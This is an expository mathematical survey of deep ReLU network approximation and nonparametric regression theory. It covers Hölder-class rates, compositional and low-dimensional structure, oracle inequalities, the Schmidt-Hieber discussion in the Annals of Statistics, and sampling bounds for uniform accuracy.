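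The deep network therefore stores $10^{10}$ bits, a little more than a gigabyte. Splines, kernel methods and lookup tables need the same number of bits, up to a constant factor, because the metric entropy of the Hölder class is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. The exponential growth in $d$, often called the curse of dimensionality, comes from the Hölder class, not from neural networks. The table lists $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

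| Inputs $d$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ | 316 |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ |
| 20 | $10^{40}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{10}$ |

Only the ratio $d/s$ matters here, so doubling the smoothness offsets doubling the dimension. When the ratio is large, greater accuracy requires many more cells. For example, with $d = 10$ and $s = 2$, halving the error takes 32 times as many cells.

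### What the constants add

A smoother function needs fewer cells but more coefficients in each. A Taylor polynomial of degree $m$ in $d$ variables has $\binom{d+m}{m}$ coefficients, where $m$ is again the largest integer strictly below $s$. For $d = 10$, this is 11 coefficients when $s = 2$, 286 when $s = 4$ and 92,378 when $s = 10$. With $s = 10$, the example needs only 100 cells but 9.2 million coefficients in total. For fixed $s$, the number of coefficients per cell grows polynomially in $d$, like $d^m$.

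Other parts of the older constructions grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$. For ten inputs, the older median smoothing contributes a factor of $3^d = 59{,}049$, compared with $2d + 1 = 21$ for Nagler's copies.

Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, removed an exponential factor from the error bound itself. The theorem of Lu and colleagues has the error $84(s+1)^d\,8^s\,(NL)^{-2s/d}$. By counting the partial derivatives more carefully, Jiao and colleagues reduce the factor in front to

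$$18\,(m+1)^2\,d^{\,m + \max(s,1)/2}$$

for functions in the Hölder class with constant 1. For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, the factor falls from 317 million to 7,200. Their bound holds outside the thin strips at the cell boundaries, and extending it to the whole cube still costs them the factor $3^d$ in width. Nagler proves that the constants for the whole cube, in width and depth as well as in the error, are at most polynomial in $d$, but does not compute them.

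Even 7,200 is a large factor when the exponent is small. If the error bound is $A\,(NL)^{-2s/d}$, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$NL \ge \left(\frac{A}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(2s)} ,$$

so the required size contains $A$ raised to the power $d/(2s)$, here 2.5. A network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 on this class. The bound of Jiao and colleagues improves on that only when $NL$ exceeds $7{,}200^{2.5}$, or 4.4 billion. With the smallest width their theorem allows, 45,600 units, the network would have about 13 trillion hidden layers. For the bound of Lu and colleagues, $NL$ would have to exceed $10^{21}$. Both theorems have the right exponent, yet neither guarantees anything at a size that anyone could build.

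Even when the prefactor is polynomial in $d$, the same calculation can give a very large network. For $s = 2$ the prefactor is $72d^2$, and raising it to the power $d/4$ makes the bound on network size grow faster than exponentially in $d$. This does not prove that networks need to be so large, since the constants in these upper bounds may be far from the best possible.

Logarithmic factors can also hide a rate. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, give an example from regression, where the best possible squared error with $n$ noisy samples is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Earlier bounds for fully connected networks had an additional factor of at least $(\log n)^4$. For $s = 1$ and $d = 10$, the product $n^{-1/6}(\log n)^4$ increases until $n$ exceeds $10^{10}$ and does not fall below 1 again until $n$ is about $10^{49}$.

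### Functions built from functions of few variables

Suppose a function of ten variables is a tree of functions of two variables. Five of these functions combine the inputs in pairs, and four more combine the results into a single number. A network can approximate each of the nine functions separately and chain the approximations. If each function has smoothness 2, approximating it to within an error of $\varepsilon_0$ takes about $1/\varepsilon_0$ cells, because $d/s$ is now $2/2 = 1$.

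Errors build up along the tree. If the partial derivatives are at most 1 in absolute value, each function changes by at most twice the larger change in its two inputs. The largest possible errors after the tree's four levels are therefore $\varepsilon_0$, $3\varepsilon_0$, $7\varepsilon_0$ and $15\varepsilon_0$. For a final error of 0.01, $\varepsilon_0$ must be 1/1,500, which takes 1,500 cells per function and 13,500 in total, compared with $10^{10}$ for a general function of ten variables with the same smoothness.

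Schmidt-Hieber treats compositions $f_0 = g_q \circ \dots \circ g_0$ in general. Each $g_i$ may have several output coordinates, and each coordinate has smoothness $s_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. The effective smoothness of level $i$ is

$$s_i^* = s_i \prod_{\ell = i+1}^{q} \min(s_\ell, 1),$$

and up to logarithmic factors, networks with $W$ nonzero weights reach an error of order

$$\max_i\; W^{-s_i^*/t_i} .$$

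The input dimension $d$ no longer appears in the exponent, and the hardest level determines the rate.

The product in the formula accounts for how later functions change an error. A Lipschitz function turns an input error of $\delta$ into an output error of at most a constant times $\delta$. Smoothness above 1 does not improve this bound, since even the identity map leaves the error unchanged. A function with smoothness 1/2, such as the square root, can turn $\delta$ into $\sqrt{\delta}$.

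For a worked case, take

$$f(x) = \sqrt{u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_{10}(x_{10})},$$

where the functions $u_i$ are nonnegative and have smoothness 2. The first level consists of the $u_i$, with $t = 1$ and effective smoothness $2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac12 = 1$, so its exponent is 1. The sum depends on ten variables, but a ReLU network computes it exactly. The square root has $t = 1$ and smoothness 1/2, so its exponent is 1/2. It is the hardest level, and an error of 0.01 takes about $10^4$ weights. If we ignored the structure, $f$ would be a function of ten variables whose smoothness can be as low as 1/2 (for example, when $u_i(x_i) = x_i$), and the count would be $100^{20} = 10^{40}$.

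Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no estimator can improve on the regression rate with the same $s_i^*$ and $t_i$ for these classes, provided that no $t_i$ exceeds the dimension of an earlier level. Kohler and Langer use fully connected networks and obtain comparable rates for compositions.

Some methods do not benefit from the structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers $f(x) = h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$, where $h$ has smoothness $s \le 1$. A network fitted by least squares has a squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ up to logarithms, while estimators that expand $f$ in a fixed wavelet basis cannot converge faster than $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. For $s = 1$ and $d = 10$, these rates are $n^{-2/3}$ and $n^{-1/6}$. A network can compute the sum $x_1 + \dots + x_d$ in its first layer, but the wavelets are products of functions of single coordinates and are not aligned with this sum.

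### Compositions and networks of unlimited width

The theorems so far measure a network by its number of weights. This is a poor measure for networks with many more weights than data points, which are common in practice. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the paper's version also includes the biases.

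Extra width need not increase this product. If we replace one unit with $k$ copies and divide each copy's bias and incoming and outgoing weights by $\sqrt{k}$, the copies together contribute the same output as the original unit, and the sums of squares stay the same.

Let $R$ be the cap on the product. For the Hölder class, Huang and colleagues prove an error of order

$$R^{-2s/(2 + d(L+1))}, \qquad L = 2\lceil \log_2(d + m) \rceil + 2 ,$$

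at any width above a threshold that depends on $R$. For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, the depth is $L = 10$ and the exponent is 1/28. Their theorem for compositions gives an exponent of 1/16 for a four-level tree of two-variable functions. The gap widens with the dimension. With 1,024 inputs, the exponent is about 1/6,400 for a general function and 1/40 for a ten-level tree.

The structure improves the rates a great deal, but they are still slow. With an exponent of 1/16, an error of 0.01 requires $R$ to be of order $10^{32}$. Huang and colleagues give no matching lower bounds, and their regression rate for a single Hölder class is slower than the best possible rate.

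They motivate the model with a claim by Poggio and Fraser and by Danhofer and colleagues that every efficiently computable function is a composition of functions of few variables. Even if this is true, the composition may have many levels. The error grew by a factor of 15 across the four levels of the tree above, and it could grow by a factor of a billion across thirty such levels. Having few variables at each step therefore gives a useful bound only if the number of levels or the growth of errors is also limited.

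### Inputs on or near a low-dimensional set

The exponent can also fall when the inputs fill only a small part of the cube, even if the target function has no special form. If all inputs lie on a smooth curve, the curve passes through roughly $K$ of the $K^{d}$ cells, and the network's output in the other cells doesn't matter. In general, a set has Minkowski dimension $d_*$ if the number of cells of side $1/K$ needed to cover it grows like $K^{d_*}$ as $K$ increases. For a smooth surface this is the ordinary dimension, but the definition also applies to irregular sets such as fractals. With $d_* = 2$, the example with ten inputs needs on the order of 100 cells instead of $10^{10}$.

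Finding the right cell becomes harder, however. On a full grid, a network can compute a cell's number from its coordinates, but there is no such formula for the cells that an arbitrary set passes through. Nagler and Langer solve this by storing codes for the locations along with the function values. The network decodes the stored locations near the input, compares them with the input's code and returns the value stored with the match. It reaches an error of order $(NL)^{-2s/d_*}$ on the set, with the same width and depth as in their result for the full cube.

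Nagler and Langer also show when a logarithm is unavoidable. If a single class of functions must work for every set of dimension $d_*$, its metric entropy must be at least of order

$$\varepsilon^{-d_*/s}\,\log(1/\varepsilon) .$$

On a full grid, neighbouring values are so closely related that one digit is enough to encode each value. But for any given $\varepsilon$, some set of dimension $d_*$ has many small pieces scattered across the cube, too far apart to predict the value on one piece from the value on another. Each value then takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ digits. Nagler and Langer show that a class designed for one fixed set can avoid this logarithmic factor. Nagler leaves open which kinds of low-dimensional sets the one-digit code can be adapted to.

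Real inputs are noisy, so they lie near a low-dimensional set at best. Nagler and Langer's theorem allows for this because it counts cells only at the scale that the target accuracy requires. Noise of size $\delta$ in each coordinate does not change the order of the count as long as the cells are at least $3\delta$ wide. For $s = 2$ and an error of 0.01, the cells are 0.1 wide, so noise of 0.03 is harmless. For an error of 0.0001, they are 0.01 wide, and the same noise can spread the inputs over many cells in all $d$ directions.

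Constants can still be large when the inputs have low intrinsic dimension. For inputs exactly on a smooth $d_*$-dimensional surface (a manifold), Jiao and colleagues replace $d$ by $d_*$ in the exponent, and the factor in front of their error bound is only linear in $d$. But the width of their network includes a factor equal to the surface's area times $(6/\tau)^{d_*}$. The reach $\tau$ is small if the surface bends sharply or comes close to touching itself. A sphere of radius 1/2 has $\tau = 1/2$, so this factor is 453 for a two-dimensional sphere and about $10^{15}$ for a 20-dimensional one.

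For inputs near a manifold, Jiao and colleagues get an effective dimension of order $d_* \log d$ and leave open whether the dependence on $d$ can be removed. Nagler and Langer get an exponent without the $\log d$ factor under their covering condition, but they do not track the constants.

The two kinds of structure can occur together. Nagler and Langer study compositions in which each component function either depends on few coordinates or receives inputs from a low-dimensional set. The component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness determines the rate. Lipschitz functions cannot raise the Minkowski dimension of a set, so if the original inputs lie in a set of dimension 3, the inputs to every later component lie in a set of dimension at most 3.

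### Smoothness that varies from place to place

A function with a single kink has Hölder smoothness 1, even if it is smooth everywhere else. *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution* (Liu, Cheng and Liao, 2024) replaces uniform smoothness with a condition based on adaptive grids. Such a grid divides a cube into $2^d$ smaller ones only where this noticeably improves a piecewise polynomial fit. To locate a jump in a function of one variable to within 1/1,024, an adaptive grid needs ten successive divisions, which produce 11 cells, whereas a uniform grid needs 1,024 cells.

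Liu and colleagues prove approximation and regression bounds for ReLU networks on the resulting class, which includes functions that jump across a boundary of dimension $d - 1$. The least-squares fit does not require knowing where the boundary lies. In high dimensions the improvement is modest when the boundary is large, because the boundary alone passes through about $K^{d-1}$ cells, which is still a billion for $d = K = 10$.

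### Checking the assumptions on real data

The best evidence for low-dimensional inputs comes from images. Jiao and colleagues cite estimates of intrinsic dimension between 9 and 43 for three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Their images contain 784, 3,072 and 150,528 numbers respectively. The intrinsic dimensions are much smaller, but not always small enough. For $s = 2$ and an error of 0.01, the cell count is $10^9$ for $d_* = 9$ and $10^{43}$ for $d_* = 43$. Reducing the second count to $10^9$ would require a target function with a smoothness of about 9.6.

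Such estimates also describe the data at a coarser scale than the theorems use. A million images occupy at most a million cells, so they cannot show how a set behaves on a grid where it should fill $10^9$ cells. No finite dataset can contradict the assumption, since some smooth curve passes through any finite number of points, though it may be so long and twisted that the constants are useless. The same is true of smoothness, since some infinitely smooth function fits any finite set of exact values at distinct inputs, though perhaps only with huge derivatives. One would need to check whether the constants are moderate, which the theorems assume.

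Compositional structure is harder still to check, because it is a property of the unknown function $f_0$. Schmidt-Hieber thinks it conceivable that many problems on which networks do well have a hidden hierarchy with small $t_i$, but points out that the data do not determine the components. Different choices of $g_0, \dots, g_q$ can produce the same $f_0$, and the most favourable choice gives the best rate.

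Ansuini and colleagues (2019), cited by Nagler and Langer, found that the hidden layers of trained networks typically map the data close to low-dimensional sets. This fits the combined model, in which later functions also receive low-dimensional inputs. The evidence is only indirect, though, because training produced those layers and they need not correspond to any components of $f_0$.

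## From an approximation bound to a least-squares regression rate

An approximation theorem guarantees only that the class contains a network close to the regression function. To bound the error of a network fitted to $n$ noisy samples, we also need to know how far the noise can move the fit from the best network in the class.

The approximation bound carries over directly to regression. If every function in the Hölder class lies within $\varepsilon$ of some network in the sup norm, then the squared $L^2(P)$ distance from $f_0$ to the nearest network, which statisticians call the squared bias, is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

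### How far noise can mislead the fit

The first section bounded the effect of the noise by $2D$, where $D$ is the largest difference between risk and training error over all networks in the class. That bound is valid but loose, because it allows for the same effect on every network, whereas fitting the noise can lower the training error only slightly for networks close to $f_0$.

To see this, take a finite class of $e^H$ functions and standard normal noise. For a function $f$ in the class, let $r$ be its root mean squared distance from $f_0$ at the $n$ sampled inputs. Multiplying out the squares gives

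$$\hat R(f) - \hat R(f_0) = r^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,(f(X_i) - f_0(X_i)) .$$

For fixed inputs, the last term is normal with standard deviation $2r/\sqrt n$. The largest of $e^H$ standard normal variables is rarely much above $\sqrt{2H}$, so the noise can lower the training error of $f$ by at most about $2r\sqrt{2H/n}$. If the class contains $f_0$, the least-squares estimator has training error no higher than $f_0$'s. Its distance $r$ therefore satisfies $r^2 \le 2r\sqrt{2H/n}$, so $r^2 \le 8H/n$. With $H = 100$ and $n = 10^6$, the ratio $H/n$ is 0.0001, while the argument with $D$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{H/n} = 0.01$.

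In general, the class does not contain $f_0$ and training does not reach the minimum. If the nearest network is at distance $a$ from $f_0$ and training stops $\Delta$ above the minimum, the same calculation gives roughly $r^2 \le 2a^2 + 2\Delta + 8H/n$.

Schmidt-Hieber proves a rigorous version for infinite classes and fresh inputs. Results of this type are called oracle inequalities, because they compare the estimator with the network that an oracle who knew $f_0$ would pick. Let $H$ now be the metric entropy of the class at accuracy $1/n$ in the sup norm, and let $\Delta$ be the expected optimization gap. If $f_0$ and all the networks take values between 0 and 1, one case of the inequality is

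$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde f - f_0\|_{L^2(P)}^2 \;\le\; 4\left(\inf_{\phi \in \mathcal F}\|\phi - f_0\|_{L^2(P)}^2 + \frac{18H + 104}{n} + \Delta\right).$$

The inequality holds for any procedure that returns a network in the class, trained or not. Its constants are loose. For $H = 100$ and $n = 10^6$, the middle term contributes 0.0076, while $H/n$ is only 0.0001.

### Balancing bias against capacity

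Let $M$ be the capacity of the network class, meaning its metric entropy. The best ReLU networks approximate the Hölder class to within order $M^{-s/d}$, as the entropy comparison two sections ago showed. Leaving out constants and the optimization gap, the squared error is then

$$M^{-2s/d} + \frac{M}{n} .$$

A larger class lowers the first term and raises the second. The numbers below are for $s = d = 2$ and a million samples.

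| Capacity $M$ | Squared bias $M^{-2}$ | Estimation term $M/n$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 |

The order of the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. This happens at $M = n^{d/(2s+d)}$, where both terms equal

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate any method can guarantee over the Hölder class. Stone proved the lower bound in 1982, and the signed bumps from the entropy argument explain it. If each of $K^d$ cells contains a bump of height about $K^{-s}$ and unknown sign, and the inputs are spread evenly, then each cell receives about $n/K^d$ samples. Averaging their noise leaves a random error of about $\sqrt{K^d/n}$. If the bumps are no higher than this, every method gets a fixed fraction of their signs wrong. The highest such bumps have $K = n^{1/(2s+d)}$,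 and mistaking their signs gives a squared error of order $K^{-2s} = n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

The best capacity depends on the smoothness $s$, which is unknown in practice. Schmidt-Hieber finds it conceivable that a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero weights would set the capacity automatically, but leaves the question open.

### A hundred trillion samples

Solving for $n$, a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires about

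$$n = \varepsilon^{-2}\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}$$

samples. The second factor is the number of cells from the previous section, and the first is the number of samples per cell that it takes to average noise of variance 1 down to $\varepsilon$. For $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are $10^{10}$ cells with $10^4$ samples each, or $10^{14}$ samples in all. With this smoothness and accuracy, every additional input multiplies the number by ten.

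With 1.2 million samples, about the number of training images in ImageNet, the same formula gives a root mean squared error of 0.14. Halving that error takes 128 times as many samples. Improving this rate requires a stronger assumption about $f_0$ or the inputs. For the tree of two-variable functions in the previous section, a million samples would be enough for an error of 0.01, again ignoring constants.

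### Depth saves weights, not samples

Very deep networks of fixed width don't learn from fewer samples than networks of fixed depth, even though their approximation error falls with the number of weights $W$ at the exponent $2s/d$ instead of $s/d$. The extra digits per weight that make them more accurate also raise their capacity, which is of order $W^2$ at fixed width but only $W$, up to logarithms, at fixed depth. In terms of capacity $C$, the approximation error is therefore of order $C^{-s/d}$ in both cases, up to logarithms.

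In the example with a million samples, the best capacity is 100. A network of fixed depth needs about 100 weights for this, and a network of fixed width needs about ten weights in ten layers. Both have a squared error of about 0.0001. If the deep network also had 100 weights, its capacity would be 10,000. Its squared bias would fall to $10^{-8}$, but the estimation term would rise to 0.01, a hundred times the error of the smaller network. (This compares upper bounds, not the actual errors of particular networks.)

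Schmidt-Hieber turns the argument around to get a limit on approximation. If small networks could approximate the Hölder class too well, least squares over these networks would beat Stone's lower bound, which is impossible. So networks with $W$ nonzero weights, all at most 1 in absolute value, can reach a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ only if

$$W L \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{-d/s}}{\log(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

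This agrees with the bounds from metric entropy and VC dimension up to the logarithm, and when $L$ is proportional to $W$, it allows exactly the doubled exponent.

### Three theorems

Schmidt-Hieber gave the first nearly optimal rate for deep ReLU networks. The theorem covers compositions of smooth functions, and a Hölder function is the case with a single component. With $M = n^{d/(2s+d)}$ as before, the network must have a width of at least order $M$, a depth of at least order $\log n$, and about $M\log n$ nonzero weights, none above 1 in absolute value. Its outputs must also stay within a fixed bound at least as large as the bound on $f_0$. The width has no upper limit, so the network can have far more potential connections than there are samples, but only those with nonzero weights count towards its capacity.

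The resulting squared error is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n)^3$. One logarithm comes from the multiplication modules, which need about $\log n$ weights per cell. The other two come from the capacity of each weight, which grows with the depth and with the number of digits needed for an accuracy of $1/n$. For a million samples and $s = d = 2$, $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ is 0.0001, and the logarithms multiply it by about 2,600, giving 0.26.

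*Correction to “Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function”* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) changed the condition on the depth but not the rate. The original proof used one grid size for all components of a composition, and the corrected proof chooses a grid size for each. For a single Hölder function with $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and a million samples, the minimum depth falls from 107 layers to 91. For a composition, it can rise if later, rougher functions reduce an earlier function's effective smoothness by more than half.

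Kohler and Langer, in *Discussion of “Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function”*, state a theorem for fully connected networks whose width is fixed and whose depth is of order $\sqrt M$ (ten layers in the example). They assume that $f_0$ has smoothness at least 1 and that large outputs $Y$ are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Their estimator is the exact minimizer of the training error, with its values cut off at a multiple of $\log n$. The weights are unrestricted, so the sup-norm entropy is infinite, but the VC dimension still limits the capacity. The squared error has an additional factor of $(\log n)^4$.

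Nagler removes the logarithms from the bound. The networks are those of the approximation theorem, with outputs clipped to $[-1, 1]$. Any width and depth work as long as $N^2L^2\log N$ is of order $M$. The bound assumes normally distributed noise and holds uniformly over all input distributions $P$. No logarithm appears because the approximation error and the entropy depend on the same quantity, $N^2L^2\log N$. Earlier results without logarithms covered only Lipschitz functions of one variable, or $s \le 1$ with a specially designed activation function.

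| | Schmidt-Hieber | Kohler and Langer | Nagler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | sparse | full | full |
| Shape | depth about $\log n$, width at least about $M$ | fixed width, depth about $\sqrt M$ | any with $N^2L^2\log N$ about $M$ |
| Largest weight | 1 | no limit | 1 |
| Training error | within about the rate of the minimum | exact minimum | within the rate of the minimum |
| Factor above the minimax rate | $(\log n)^3$ | $(\log n)^4$ | constant |

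Some earlier constructions use exponentially large weights, which raise the entropy of fixed-width networks from order $L^2$ to order $L^3$. The same balance then gives a squared error of $n^{-4s/(4s+3d)}$. For $s = d$, this is $n^{-0.57}$ instead of $n^{-0.67}$. An argument based on the VC dimension avoids this loss but reintroduces logarithmic factors.

### The gap between training and the minimum

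All three theorems assume that the training error is close to its global minimum over the class, and the bound is no better than this assumption. Schmidt-Hieber makes the dependence explicit. If the expected gap $\Delta$ is at most of the order of the rate, logarithms included, the rate holds. If $\Delta$ is larger, then

$$\frac{\Delta}{C'} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde f - f_0\|_{L^2(P)}^2 \;\le\; C'\,\Delta$$

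for a constant $C'$. So a procedure that always stops 0.01 above the minimum has a squared error of order 0.01, however many samples it gets. The lower bound holds because, in a class of such limited capacity, training error ranks the networks almost correctly. A network that fits the data clearly worse than the best one is also clearly worse on fresh data.

The required precision can be high. With $s = d = 2$, a million observations and noise of variance 1, a good network has a training error of about 1, which must be within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The training error of $f_0$ varies by about $\sqrt{2/n} = 0.0014$ between datasets of this size. Even if we know the noise variance, we can't tell from the training error whether the condition holds, because we don't know the minimum for the particular dataset.

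None of this bounds $\Delta$ for an actual training method. Schmidt-Hieber describes a heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets which suggests that the local minima of the training error lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. If someone proved this, the width of the band would bound $\Delta$ for every method that ends in a local minimum. Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, point out that the proofs available at the time were for networks with linear or quadratic activation, which approximate poorly.

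Recent theorems still carry the gap as a separate term. Li (2026), in *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements*, treats data with several measurements from each of $n$ units, such as repeated visits by the same patients. With $m$ measurements per patient, the squared error is of order

$$\frac1n + (nm)^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

up to logarithms, plus the expected gap. The first term reflects differences between patients, and no network can remove it. For $s = d = 2$ and 1,000 patients with 1,000 measurements each, it is 0.001, ten times the second term, so further measurements of the same patients would hardly help.

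### The discussion in the *Annals of Statistics*

The *Annals of Statistics* published Schmidt-Hieber's paper in 2020 with four comments and a reply. Much of the exchange concerned whether a theorem about sparse networks and near-perfect minimization can explain the networks people train.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in their discussion of the paper, first examined sparsity. The theorem allows only networks with fewer nonzero weights than samples, up to a logarithmic factor. They looked at VGG-19, an image classifier with about 143 million parameters, trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. About 123 million of these parameters are in fully connected layers. The trained weights in the first of these layers are nearly normally distributed, with no sign of a large group at zero.

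Schmidt-Hieber (2020) replied in a *Rejoinder* that pruning methods can delete about 90% of the weights in fully connected layers without loss of performance. This supports sparsity, but a gap remains. If the figure applied to VGG-19, those layers would still have about 12 million weights, ten times the number of images.

Kohler and Langer offered their theorem for fully connected networks as evidence that sparsity is unnecessary. Schmidt-Hieber objected that the theorem's extremely deep and narrow networks differ in many ways from those in use, and that they need weights that jump as the target changes, which may hint at instability in training. Nagler's theorem has since answered the first objection by covering fully connected networks of fixed depth with bounded weights. It does not fully answer the second, because its construction packs digits into the weights, although networks of fixed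 depth can reach the minimax rate up to logarithms without doing so.

A second criticism was about constants. For a sum of $d$ functions of one variable each, the rate does not depend on $d$, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the proof works only once the sample size $n$ exceeds about $d^d$, which is ten billion for ten inputs. To fix this, they suggested adding the terms in pairs instead of all at once. Schmidt-Hieber also suggested building a separate network for each term and adding the outputs, which makes the bound grow only linearly in $d$.

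The hardest objection to answer was computational. Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks on noiseless samples of two functions of 500 inputs, both of the form $\varphi(\theta \cdot x)$ for a random unit vector $\theta$. In the first, $\varphi$ was a rescaled hyperbolic tangent, and in the second, a combination of powers of the hyperbolic tangent chosen to have no component along polynomials of degree four or less. The theory suggests a squared error of order $(\log n)^2/n$ for both, about 0.002 for 75,000 samples. Networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 units learned the first function from little data, but had difficulty with the second even with 250,000 samples.

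Approximation was not the obstacle, because the second function varies in a single direction, and one hidden layer of 100 units can approximate it closely if every unit's weight vector points in that direction. The experiment also doesn't refute the theorem, which holds only for sufficiently large $n$ and for near-minimizers within a class of controlled capacity. But it shows that two targets the theorem does not distinguish can differ greatly in difficulty for stochastic gradient descent (training in small steps, each computed from a few samples).

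In reply, Schmidt-Hieber cited simulations with Eckle in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds and training could even learn the multiplication network from the proof. Training succeeded only with careful initialization, and sometimes had to be restarted after getting stuck at a large training error. The simulations support the constructions, but Schmidt-Hieber also concedes that $\Delta$ depends on the initialization.

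Shamir (2020), in another *Discussion of* the paper, wrote as a computer scientist and stressed that many questions about computational tractability remain open. According to the rejoinder, Shamir argued that statistical guarantees should involve specific learning methods. Schmidt-Hieber defended separating the guarantees from specific methods, because the theorem bounds the error of any method in terms of its $\Delta$ and some idealization is unavoidable. He agreed that this shifts the difficulty to estimating $\Delta$.

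In another discussion of the paper, Kutyniok (2020) examined the result separately in terms of expressivity, optimization and generalization. According to the rejoinder, Kutyniok wanted function classes defined independently of the method, while Shamir preferred classes made of networks. Schmidt-Hieber saw merit in both, but noted that a generic class such as Hölder's lets one compare networks with other estimators.

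The rejoinder also explains why image classifiers seem to need far fewer examples than the regression rates suggest. Most labels in image datasets are correct, so the task is closer to interpolating exact values than to averaging out noise. If the classes are also well separated, much faster rates are possible.

### When the network fits the noise

The oracle inequality gives a good bound from a small training error only if the class is small. Kohler and Krzyżak study a large class, in which a huge number of small networks are placed side by side, with the logistic activation $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ instead of ReLU. The inner weights start at random, the output weights start at zero, and gradient descent updates all of them. If distinct inputs are not too close together and the outputs are not too large, then with probability at least $1 - 1/n$ the final training error is within $1/(n\log n)$ of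 the smallest training error that any function could have.

Even in the smallest case this theorem allows, with one input, it uses $n^{37}$ small networks and $2n^{97}$ training steps, far more than is practical. However, the second half of the argument applies to every estimator that fits the data this closely, including ReLU networks.

Suppose the inputs take only $n$ values, all equally likely, and each output is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. The regression function is then zero everywhere, which is as smooth as a function can be. About 37% of the possible inputs occur exactly once in the data. At each of these, a function that fits the data returns nearly $+1$ or $-1$, so its squared error is about 1. The average squared error is therefore at least about 0.37, and more data do not lower it if the number of possible inputs grows with $n$. Kohler and Krzyżak prove a lower bound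 of 1/6 for their networks in the worst case over input distributions, for all large $n$. Other estimators attain the minimax rate over the same distributions.

This is consistent with the oracle inequality. A class that can fit every pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ at $n$ points contains at least $2^n$ clearly different functions. Its entropy is at least $0.69n$, so the term $H/n$ is at least $0.69$ however large $n$ is.

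The result depends on inputs having a positive probability of recurring. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that some estimators fit every data point and still attain the optimal rate, provided the inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero. This is possible because adding a very narrow spike at each data point to a smooth fit, as in the first section, makes it pass through all the data while adding almost nothing to the $L^2(P)$ error. If $P$ puts its mass on the data points themselves, the error depends only on the values at those points, where the spikes are.

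Schmidt-Hieber doubts that training produces such narrow spikes. For a simplified network with one input, one hidden layer and fixed inner weights, he argues that stochastic gradient descent started at zero ends near the natural cubic spline, the interpolating curve with the least total squared curvature. Where several neighbouring outputs lie above $f_0$, this smooth curve stays above $f_0$ between them too. With standard normal noise, the probability that three neighbouring outputs all lie at least 0.5 above $f_0$ is about 3%, whatever $n$ is. The error therefore does not go to zero as $n$ grows, even when the inputs have a density. He conjectures that the same holds for deep networks, and that noisy regression needs further regularization to make the network smooth the data instead of passing through it.

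## How many samples it takes to be accurate at every input

The regression rates in the previous section bound the average error, so a network that meets them may still be far off on a small part of the cube. This matters if the network replaces a solver for a physical equation, or if its inputs later come from a different distribution than the training data. The number of samples needed for accuracy at every input depends heavily on what we assume about the target. If the target lies in a Hölder ball, this takes only slightly more samples than accuracy on average, but if we know only that small networks approximate the target well, the number can be extremely large.

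### A bump between the sample points

Suppose first that there is no noise. An algorithm may look up the exact value of $f$ at $m$ points of its choice and must return a function close to $f$ everywhere. (From here on, $m$ is the number of noiseless samples.)

If we split the cube into at least $2m$ equal cells, at least half of them contain none of the $m$ sample points. In one of these empty cells, we place a bump from the entropy argument, with height of order $m^{-s/d}$. The sampled values are all zero whether the bump is positive or negative, so the algorithm returns the same output in both cases, and in at least one of them its error is at least the height of the bump. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a uniform error of smaller order than $m^{-s/d}$.

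Choosing each point based on the earlier values does not help, because a deterministic algorithm always picks the same next point as long as every value so far is zero. Choosing points at random does not help either, because if we draw the bump's cell at random, any $m$ points miss it with probability at least 1/2.

Classical methods reach this rate. If each cell has enough sample points to determine a polynomial of the right degree, the polynomials have an error of order $m^{-s/d}$. For $s = 2$, linear interpolation in each coordinate is enough. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, point out that about as many samples as coefficients are therefore enough, so polynomials have no gap between what they can approximate and what an algorithm can recover from samples.

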